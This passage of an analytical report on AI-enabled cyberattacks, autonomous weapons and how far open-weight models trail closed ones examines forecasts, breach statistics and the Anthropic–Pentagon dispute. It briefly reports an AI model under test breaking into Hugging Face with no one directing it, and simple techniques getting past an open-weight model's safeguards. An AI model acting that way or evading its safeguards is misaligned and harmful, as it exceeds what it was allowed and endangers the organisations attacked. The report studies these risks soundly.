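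The NCSC judged that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

Familiar attacks can do much more harm when they take less work to carry out. Suppose one organisation in 50 has left a serious weakness exposed. A person who can examine ten organisations a week will find one about every five weeks. Software that examines 1,000 a week will find about 20, even if it is no more skilled than the person. The fact that such attacks are preventable is also less reassuring than it sounds, because many organisations have ignored the same advice for years.

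The US evidence supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dated 5 December, warns of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells the agency to write that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

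The FBI did not name victims or culprits. Skinner said the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, which is too vague to calculate a rate from. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

### Japan's 830 reports

Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission published these counts for 2026 in *Recent Trends in Personal Data Leaks from Unauthorised Access*. The daily rates are calculated from them.

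| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about nine times the rate in spring. Reports had already increased by 29% from August to September. If they had grown by 29% again, there would have been about 200 in the first 16 days of October, so growth at that rate does not explain roughly 630 of the reports.

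AI is one possible explanation, but the commission's table does not record whether attackers used it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports a belief that AI tools helped with many of the breaches, but does not say who believes this or how many breaches they mean.

There may also have been fewer attacks that each produced more reports. When someone breaks into a contractor that holds a company's data, both the contractor and the company may report it. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a later attack, on 13 November, on a data service that affected about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more than the 2,094 reports the commission received from the start of April to 16 October.

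A private survey in the same article found that breaches at such shared services rose from fewer than 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November. The number of reports could therefore have grown much faster than the number of attacks. The October figures are also preliminary. In 197 of the 830 cases, nobody yet knew how many people were affected, compared with five of the 166 cases in April.

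The increase in breach reports is too large to dismiss, and it came at about the same time as the rises in Britain and the United States, but AI's share of it is unknown.

### Why incidents are hard to count

Incident statistics include only attacks that somebody notices. The NCSC considers current AI tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be stealthier. Recorded incidents could then fall even as attacks increase. If defenders detected half of 1,000 attacks this year and a fifth of 1,500 next year, the count would fall from 500 to 300.

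Publicity can raise the count of AI attacks. The FBI published signs of one widely used tool on 13 November and updated them in December. Organisations that check for those signs will find attacks they would have missed or blamed on a human hacker.

Many victims also keep quiet, because admitting an attack can drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. Japan's reporting requirement reduces this problem, but the commission's table leaves out sectors such as finance and telecoms, whose companies report through other authorities.

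A company that has found and reported a break-in may still be unable to tell whether AI was involved. Speed is a clue, but hackers used fast automated tools long before they had language models. An attacker who used AI only to plan the operation may leave no trace of it on the victim's network. Counts of attack tools are also hard to interpret, because they can include tools run by researchers and security testers. ThreatRoundup relays a count of 8,427 control pages for the tool in the FBI's warning, some of which belong to these groups. Still, 90% of the pages first appeared after the tool was removed from a major code-sharing site, which is good evidence that the removal did not stop it spreading.

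The most important missing number is how many attacks would have happened without AI. The 2025 espionage group was well funded and might have attacked many of the same organisations by hand. Britain also had many attacks before the autumn rise. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, or about 40 a month. Researchers can't measure AI's effect with a randomised trial, as they could in a laboratory, because they can't decide which criminals use it. The closest substitute might be to track a group after an AI company bans it, though the group could switch to another model.

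### How the NCSC's forecasts did

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, with an outlook to 2025, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. Both use a likelihood scale that British intelligence analysts share. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, and "unlikely" 25 to 35%.

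| Outlook | Claim | Likelihood | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | NCSC reported this in 2024, without a count |
| 2024 | AI will add to the global ransomware threat | Likely | No figure isolates AI's contribution |
| 2024 | More advanced uses will appear before 2025 | Unlikely | No major case before 2025 |
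| 2024 | AI will help even highly capable states only minimally in moving through a network after a break-in | Not stated | Contradicted by Anthropic's account of September 2025 |
| 2025 | Attacks will grow through improvements to existing methods, not new ones | Highly likely | Matches the NCSC's finding of November 2026 |
| 2025 | AI attack tools will spread to more kinds of attackers | Highly likely | FBI warned of use by criminals and state-sponsored groups |
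| 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility | No agreed measure |
| 2025 | Attackers will develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Not yet, though AI does most of the work |

The agency was mostly right about the kind of change to expect, but its safest claims are also the hardest to prove wrong. The 2024 outlook ends by saying that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers have made effective use of AI. If that is the test, any such increase would count as a success for the forecast, even if AI didn't cause it. The evidence is not independent either, since the agency that made the forecast also reported, in its annual review, that criminals were using AI to raise the volume and impact of attacks (NCSC, 2024).

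The NCSC's reasoning in 2024 was less accurate than its conclusions. It expected sophisticated use of AI to remain limited to well-resourced groups, partly because they would need high-quality data to train their own AI. The 2025 espionage group was well resourced, but it used a commercial model and mostly free, publicly available tools. Once attackers no longer needed their own training data, there was less reason to expect groups with fewer resources to stay behind.

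The forecast about full automation is still open. At a probability of 30%, it would score 0.09 if no such attack appears and 0.49 if one does. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes the forecast harder to judge, because an AI model under test carried out the break-in with no attacker directing it. The NCSC's claim was about what attackers would develop, so on a natural reading the incident does not count. A judge who cared only about whether AI could carry out a fully automated attack might count it.

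More recent forecasts have come true sooner than the NCSC expected. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. In November 2026, his agency described AI agents that exploited familiar weaknesses in several sectors. Whether that counts as "at scale" is debatable, but most of the predicted change had happened more than a year before 2028.

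A shorter-range forecast was more accurate. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI would probably raise cyber risk "over the coming months", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dates the rise in Britain to September.

Even the NCSC seems to have needed time to recognise that rise. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the increase since September. The two statements may refer to slightly different things, but a forecast judged by official statements would have had different answers at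 the start and end of November.

The NCSC now considers it "highly likely" (an 80 to 90% chance) that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of its press release, *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), leaves out "highly likely".

### From the laboratory to real use

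The time between a laboratory demonstration and real use depends heavily on which demonstration one chooses.

| Demonstration or release | Date | Earliest reported use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo exploits most of one class of software flaw | 2024 | Mid-September 2025 | 9 to 20 months |
| Mythos Preview completes both of AISI's simulated networks | Spring 2026 | Mid-September 2025 | Use came first, by about half a year |
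| Developers release an automated security-testing tool | July 2026 | August 2026 | Two months at most |

Laboratory tests are harder than real attacks in some ways, which helps explain the second comparison. AISI's tests had no defenders, but the model had to finish without human help. The spies had people to approve each stage and discard false results, so they could use a model that would have failed AISI's test. Anyone waiting for a model to complete such a test alone would have had no warning of the 2025 campaign.

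The third gap is so short because attackers could download a finished tool instead of building one. A forecaster who took the first gap as typical would have greatly overestimated the time available to prepare.

All three gaps end on the date of the attack rather than its announcement, which came about two months later for the espionage campaign and three for the tool. Attackers could have secretly used AI earlier, which would make the true gaps shorter. The first gap would be longer if there was a demonstration before GPT-4 Turbo's.

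### Gains for defenders

AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. The British government tested AI on its own networks. Martin reports that a pilot planned for four weeks grew into a larger project and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical.

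These counts of flaws have the same limitation as counts of attacks. They do not show how many break-ins the repairs prevented. A repair also protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can alert attackers to the flaw. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days and would almost certainly shrink further.

Formal proofs could do more than finding and fixing bugs one at a time, because they show mathematically that a program cannot have a particular kind of flaw. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody chose to prove, and it doesn't protect against stolen passwords or old systems that their owners never replaced. Proofs would not fix the neglect of basic security that led to most of what the NCSC saw in autumn 2026.

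The NCSC argues in its annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can change them. According to Martin, David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature. Both views can be right, since an attacker can adopt a new tool in an afternoon while a hospital may need years to replace its computers.

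A prediction of harm has to account for both attacks and defences. Suppose AI makes attempted break-ins five times as common and better defences halve the share that succeed. There would still be two and a half times as many successful break-ins, probably concentrated among organisations that had not improved their defences. In 2025, the NCSC expected such a divide, giving only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

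## Autonomous weapons: predictions and battlefield reports

Wreckage from a drone strike may not show whether the drone chose its own target or a person steered it, just as a company investigating a cyberattack may never learn whether AI carried it out. People have been predicting autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and by some definitions such weapons existed long before those predictions.

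### What counts as autonomous

Weapons called "autonomous" vary widely in how much they do without a person. One drone might stay on course to a target its pilot picked before the radio link was lost. Another might fly to an area and pick the target itself. A third might be given only a goal, then plan the route, find a target and decide how to attack.

Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's main rule on autonomous weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 analysis of drone warfare). *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds similar definitions at the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and points out that they also cover mundane systems that have existed for decades, such as guns that automatically fire at missiles approaching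 a ship.

The date when autonomous weapons "arrived" therefore depends on the definition.

| What the weapon does without a person | When it arrived |
|---|---|
| Stays on a target that a person chose | Decades ago for guided missiles, and by November 2025 for AI-assisted drones in Ukraine |
| Selects and attacks any kind of target | Decades ago |
| Searches for people who fit a description and attacks them | Possibly March 2020, in Libya |
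| Plans and carries out a whole mission | Not by mid-2026, according to CSIS |

Governments have disagreed for years about whether autonomous weapons exist. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, described a UN meeting at which some participants argued that existing systems were autonomous weapons, while Britain maintained that such weapons "do not and may never" exist. Both sides could have been describing the same equipment, since they had not agreed on what the term means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that there is still no agreement.

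CSIS wants to extend the American definition of autonomous weapons to the software that directs drones. Suppose a program picks a target and sends a drone to attack it without anyone's approval. The drone alone would not seem autonomous, because it only flew where the program sent it. But the program and the drone together selected and attacked a target without a person. A forecast about "autonomous drones" could miss such a system.

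The official definition may also start to change more often. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the January 2023 version of the directive the first major update since 2012. In June 2026 the White House ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Forecasters who use the directive's definition should specify the version, as they should when they use a company's capability thresholds.

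International law won't supply a definition soon. A UN conference on conventional weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the instrument as having no clear content or settled legal status. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that experts will continue drafting until 2028.

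### The 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that deploying autonomous weapons would be "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". AI and robotics researchers announced the letter at a conference on 28 July 2015, and it has since collected more than 34,000 signatures, according to the institute.

The full text, which Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduces, is more precise than most predictions of this kind. It counts, for example, armed quadcopters that "search for and eliminate people meeting certain pre-defined criteria", but excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions".

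"Within years, not decades" is less precise. It could mean within ten years, a deadline that passed in July 2025, or within twenty, which has not passed yet. The prediction was also about feasibility, so one convincing demonstration would be enough to fulfill it, even if no army used such a weapon.

On that reading the letter was probably right, even with the earlier deadline. A Turkish company was selling a drone with an advertised autonomous mode by 2020, and drones that recognise targets were in ordinary use in Ukraine by mid-2026. But the letter did not specify how well the weapon had to work. A drone that finds people who fit a description and is wrong half the time may be "feasible" to deploy, but few armies would use it near their own soldiers. If the signatories meant a weapon that armies could trust, it is much less clear that they were right.

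### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

*Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners released in 2017, depicts tiny autonomous drones that find and kill individual people. Terrorists get hold of them and carry out mass killings around the world. The film gives no date, so its timing can't be judged, but its critics set out what would have to be true for the story to happen.

The best-known critic was Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive. He called the film "very much science fiction" in an article that CNAS (2017) excerpts. He accepted that the technology existed. His objection, as quoted by Mind Matters (2018), was to four assumptions that he rated from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful":

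- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Nothing like the film's mass killings seems to have happened by December 2026, so Scharre's prediction of the outcome has held up better than the film's. His record on the assumptions is more mixed. Governments did start using small lethal drones in very large numbers. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. But Ukraine is using them to fight an invading army, and most need a pilot.

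Jamming the radio link between drone and pilot disables many drones in Ukraine, but it would be much less effective against the drones in the film, which have no pilot. Scharre's point about defences therefore gets weaker as autonomy improves. The fourth assumption began to look more plausible within a few months, when Scharre (2018) noted in a follow-up, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, that several non-state groups had just launched "saturation attacks with drones".

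The two sides mostly agreed about the technology. In a passage excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that their disagreements were as much about politics and how institutions react as about engineering. A better forecast of drone technology would therefore not have settled the argument.

Later forecasts are often vaguer than the 2015 letter. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said of autonomous weapons that "someday it'll be real and we're starting to see earlier versions of that". CSIS expects that software will "soon" select and attack targets without a human operator. Neither forecast can be given a Brier score because neither includes a date.

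### Libya, 2020

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from a UN expert panel. Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues (2021), in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*, described fighting around Tripoli in which government-aligned forces pursued commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with weapons that included the Kargu-2, an attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) dates the drone's likely use to March 2020 and adds that this would be the debut of "killer robots" in war "if confirmed".

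The panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The "or" leaves open which kind of weapon attacked whom, and "remotely engaged" could suggest that people were controlling the attack.

The report became famous for its next sentence, in which the panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets" without a data connection to an operator. That describes what the weapons could do. The Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control (KPBS, 2021), so finding one on a battlefield does not show which mode its operators had used.

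The case counts under the Pentagon's definition only if a Kargu-2 took part in the attack, its autonomous mode was on, and it selected the target itself. The panel's account is fairly good evidence of the first condition and weak evidence of the other two. According to a *New York Times* article copied in the AI Incident Database, the panel described the attack only briefly in a 548-page document.

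Legal specialists have described the episode more cautiously than the headlines did. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* calls it a "possible use" of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* uses the report as a teaching case, and the ICRC warns that the facts in its cases "may not always be proven".

Suppose someone had given a 20% chance in 2019 that an autonomous weapon would attack people by the end of 2020. A judge who counted the Libya case as such an attack would give that forecast a Brier score of 0.64, and a judge who did not would give it 0.04. More than six years after the attack, the public evidence does not show which judge would be right.

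### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides much more evidence. This evidence is easier to judge if we separate capabilities that have only been claimed, those that have worked in a demonstration, and those that troops have fielded, meaning they use them in ordinary operations.

Militaries already use guidance that keeps a drone on its target. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) cites a November 2025 Reuters report that both Ukrainian and Russian forces had deployed drones that use cameras and computer vision to lock onto targets. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine by mid-2026. These functions are useful because jamming can cut a drone's radio link. A drone that loses its link usually crashes or drifts off course, but one that has already locked on can finish the attack.

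It is less clear whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous weapons, and CSIS gives conflicting answers. Early in its analysis, it concludes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Later it warns that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

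The two statements are compatible if "fully autonomous" means that the V2U can find and attack a target alone, while "end-to-end" also requires planning the mission. But CSIS does not make this distinction explicit, and the second statement appears in an argument that the United States should hurry. The first statement is safer to rely on. It also goes against what CSIS calls "marketing noise" from an industry that benefits from claims of autonomy.

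Both armies send reconnaissance drones, bombers and one-way attack drones on missions together. These groups are easy to mistake for autonomous swarms, but each drone typically has its own pilot. Lee also cites a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models. Russia-based developers used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones that could coordinate with one another, and loaded it onto real hardware for simulations. Anthropic could see what the developers asked Claude to do, but software that works in a simulation can still fail in bad weather or under jamming, so the case is a demonstration at most.

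The number of drones is not evidence of autonomy either. CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 long-range Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities, but only 222 missiles. These figures reflect how cheap and useful drones are, which would be true even if a person chose every target.

Crew size is a better measure. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. If one person could supervise ten drones, the number of people per drone would fall by a factor of 30 to 60. An army might hide how its software works, but it would have trouble hiding such a large change in staffing. But a smaller crew would show only that machines were doing more of the work,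 and the commander might still be choosing the targets.

### American programmes and their deadlines

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The target, due by August 2025, was unusually specific, but it isn't clear that the programme met it. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025, has replaced Replicator.

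Funding has since grown much faster than demonstrated progress in the technology. The new group started with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress on 29 April 2026 that the Pentagon would "shortly announce" a command for autonomous warfare. He announced it five months later (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The word "creates" in that title may have been premature. Two months after the announcement, an internal memo was still setting deadlines to firm up the command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) says Hegseth "proposed" it in September. A forecast that the command would exist by the end of October could therefore have been judged either right or wrong.

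None of these targets specified what a weapon must do without a human operator. Replicator could have delivered every drone on time even if the drones still needed a pilot for the difficult parts of a mission. A target that tested autonomy would have to specify the task, the conditions and an acceptable error rate.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The acceptable rate of mistakes was also central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In the summer of 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). It later demanded that the companies allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans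 and on fully autonomous weapons.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argued that even the most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to run weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. But Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

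The department worried that the model might refuse an order. Michael recalled asking himself what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the middle of a fight and left American forces at risk (Fortune, 2026). SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him as wanting "a reliable, steady partner" who won't "wig out in the middle".

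So the two sides meant different things by "reliable". Anthropic was mainly worried about a weapon attacking when it shouldn't, and the department about a system failing to act when it should. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. A model that holds back in uncertain cases will attack fewer wrong targets but also let more real threats through.

The setting matters just as much. Suppose a system identifies vehicles correctly 99% of the time, and it watches a road with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones. It would attack about 10 of each, so half its attacks would be mistakes. If the same system faced only 10 incoming missiles, its only possible error would be to miss one.

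Nearly all of Michael's examples involved defence against missiles or drones. In one, there are 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator might be unable to tell what they were aiming at. In another, a laser protects sleeping soldiers from drones. Amodei compared AI with the judgement of "highly trained, professional troops". Those troops probably have a large advantage on a road full of civilians, but in 90 seconds they may not have time to use their judgement, so even a flawed machine could be an improvement.

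Michael said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. If he is right about the exceptions, the two sides were close on the easiest cases, and much of their remaining disagreement was about who would decide the next case. Michael thought existing laws and the department's own rules on autonomy should settle it. He also told reporters "We want guardrails", as long as companies tuned them for military work.

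The definition of autonomy was a problem here too. In February, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). About a week later, Michael defended a laser that shoots down drones by itself, which seems to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon in the department's own directive. The two statements are compatible only if Parnell had a narrower definition in mind.

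In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during an operation.

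Neither ruling is evidence about how reliable the models are. The appeals court decided that the department's fear was reasonable, which it could be even if no model had ever shut down in a fight. Neither side's public case includes an error rate for attacks on wrong targets or for refusals. The dispute concerned general models like Claude, whereas a drone can lock onto a vehicle with a much smaller vision system. Amodei could therefore be right about Claude even if armies have already fielded autonomous drones.

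### What outsiders cannot check

Autonomous weapons have no public equivalent of language model tests, which have many faults but let several groups give the same questions to the same model and compare the results. No shared benchmark measures how often a drone picks the right target, so nobody can draw a trend line like METR's or calculate a capability gap in percentage points. Outsiders also can't buy access to a Russian V2U to test it.

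Armies keep their weapons' performance secret because an enemy could exploit any weaknesses. Much of the remaining information comes from manufacturers, who have a reason to exaggerate. KPBS wrote that the Kargu-2 "purports to use" machine learning, and a reporter relying on the maker's description can say little more. Governments can also have reasons to mislead. An army might exaggerate its weapons' autonomy to frighten an enemy, or deny it to avoid legal trouble.

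Human control is the hardest part to observe. If a drone hits its target after losing its radio link, an observer can infer that something on board was guiding it, but the pilot may have chosen the target seconds before the link failed. Even a recording of a person approving each attack would leave doubt about human control, because someone who approves a target every five seconds may just be accepting the computer's choices.

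Official reviews have not filled this gap. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need one, or the department had waived the requirement, which the directive allows for urgent military need. An outsider could not tell which was true, and so could not infer from the lack of reviews how close such weapons were. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon mistakenly thought it banned autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the military was stockpiling them.

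Even the company that supplies the AI may not know how the military uses it. OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms and planned to rely partly on classifiers to enforce its limits. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a source who pointed out that these classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed the decision to attack before the strike.

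## How soon downloadable models catch up

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. These measures don't work on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computers, so the safeguards on a leading closed model delay misuse only until a comparable open-weight model appears. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this interval "preparation time" for defenders.

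Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily, and sometimes doesn't need to. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese open-weight model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build working attacks when the request left out the malicious purpose. Anthropic tested the next version in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

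### Points and months

People measure how far open-weight models are behind closed models either by the difference in their scores on a given day or by how many months later open-weight models reach the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both measures for 3 December 2026, using an index of general ability.

| Model | Score | Points behind the leader | Days behind |
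|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 337 | 31 | 93 |
| Ergo, from Amazon | 323 | 45 | 177 |

Raschka fills in the last column by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Closed models improve in uneven steps, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 31 points correspond to 93 days, while the 14 points between it and Ergo correspond to another 84.

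A large jump by a closed model immediately widens the gap in scores but leaves the lag in months unchanged. This happened in spring 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, had similar cyber abilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. But Claude Mythos Preview, released between the two, scored 57% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, while GLM-5.2 scored 21%. It would be accurate to say either that open-weight models were four months behind or that they had less than half the leading model's score.

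Time horizons can be used to roughly convert a lag in months into a difference in ability. If the leading model's time horizon doubles every *d* months, it is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as that of an open-weight model *L* months behind. At AISI's cyber doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 6.5 months means the leader's horizon is 2.6 times as long. If the doubling time fell to 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a horizon 3.5 times as long. The difference in ability can therefore grow even if the lag stays constant.

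The measured lag also depends on the dates chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model replaced it. The measure excludes closed models that companies have built but not released.

### Has the lag shrunk?

Epoch AI's latest cyber estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table compares it with other estimates since late 2025.

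| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| AISI, using outside data | December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
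| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Ergo, general ability | 6 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The Decoder offers an explanation for a longer lag in hacking, based on Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), but Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible but would not apply to a company that taught its model hacking directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 by letting it practise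 in controlled environments.

Over a longer period, the lag has both grown and shrunk. SemiAnalysis calls Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 was released, and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. But *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The peak and the low are only about a month apart, so a single release can change the measured lag a great deal.

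Raschka's figures don't show a steady decline in the gap either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

AISI's cyber tests provide the most consistent comparison for dangerous capabilities. On these tests, downloadable models lagged by 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. The cyber lag has therefore probably shrunk since 2025, but there is little sign that it is approaching zero.

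### Did an open-weight model match Mythos Preview on time?

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, one with similar cyber abilities would appear between 7 October and 7 November 2026. AISI's July estimate gives a wider window, starting on 7 August, but AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

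Kimi K3 did not reach that level in the summer. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, used ExploitBench to test whether models could produce attacks that let the attacker run any code on the target, the most severe outcome. Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models succeeded on an average of 20.

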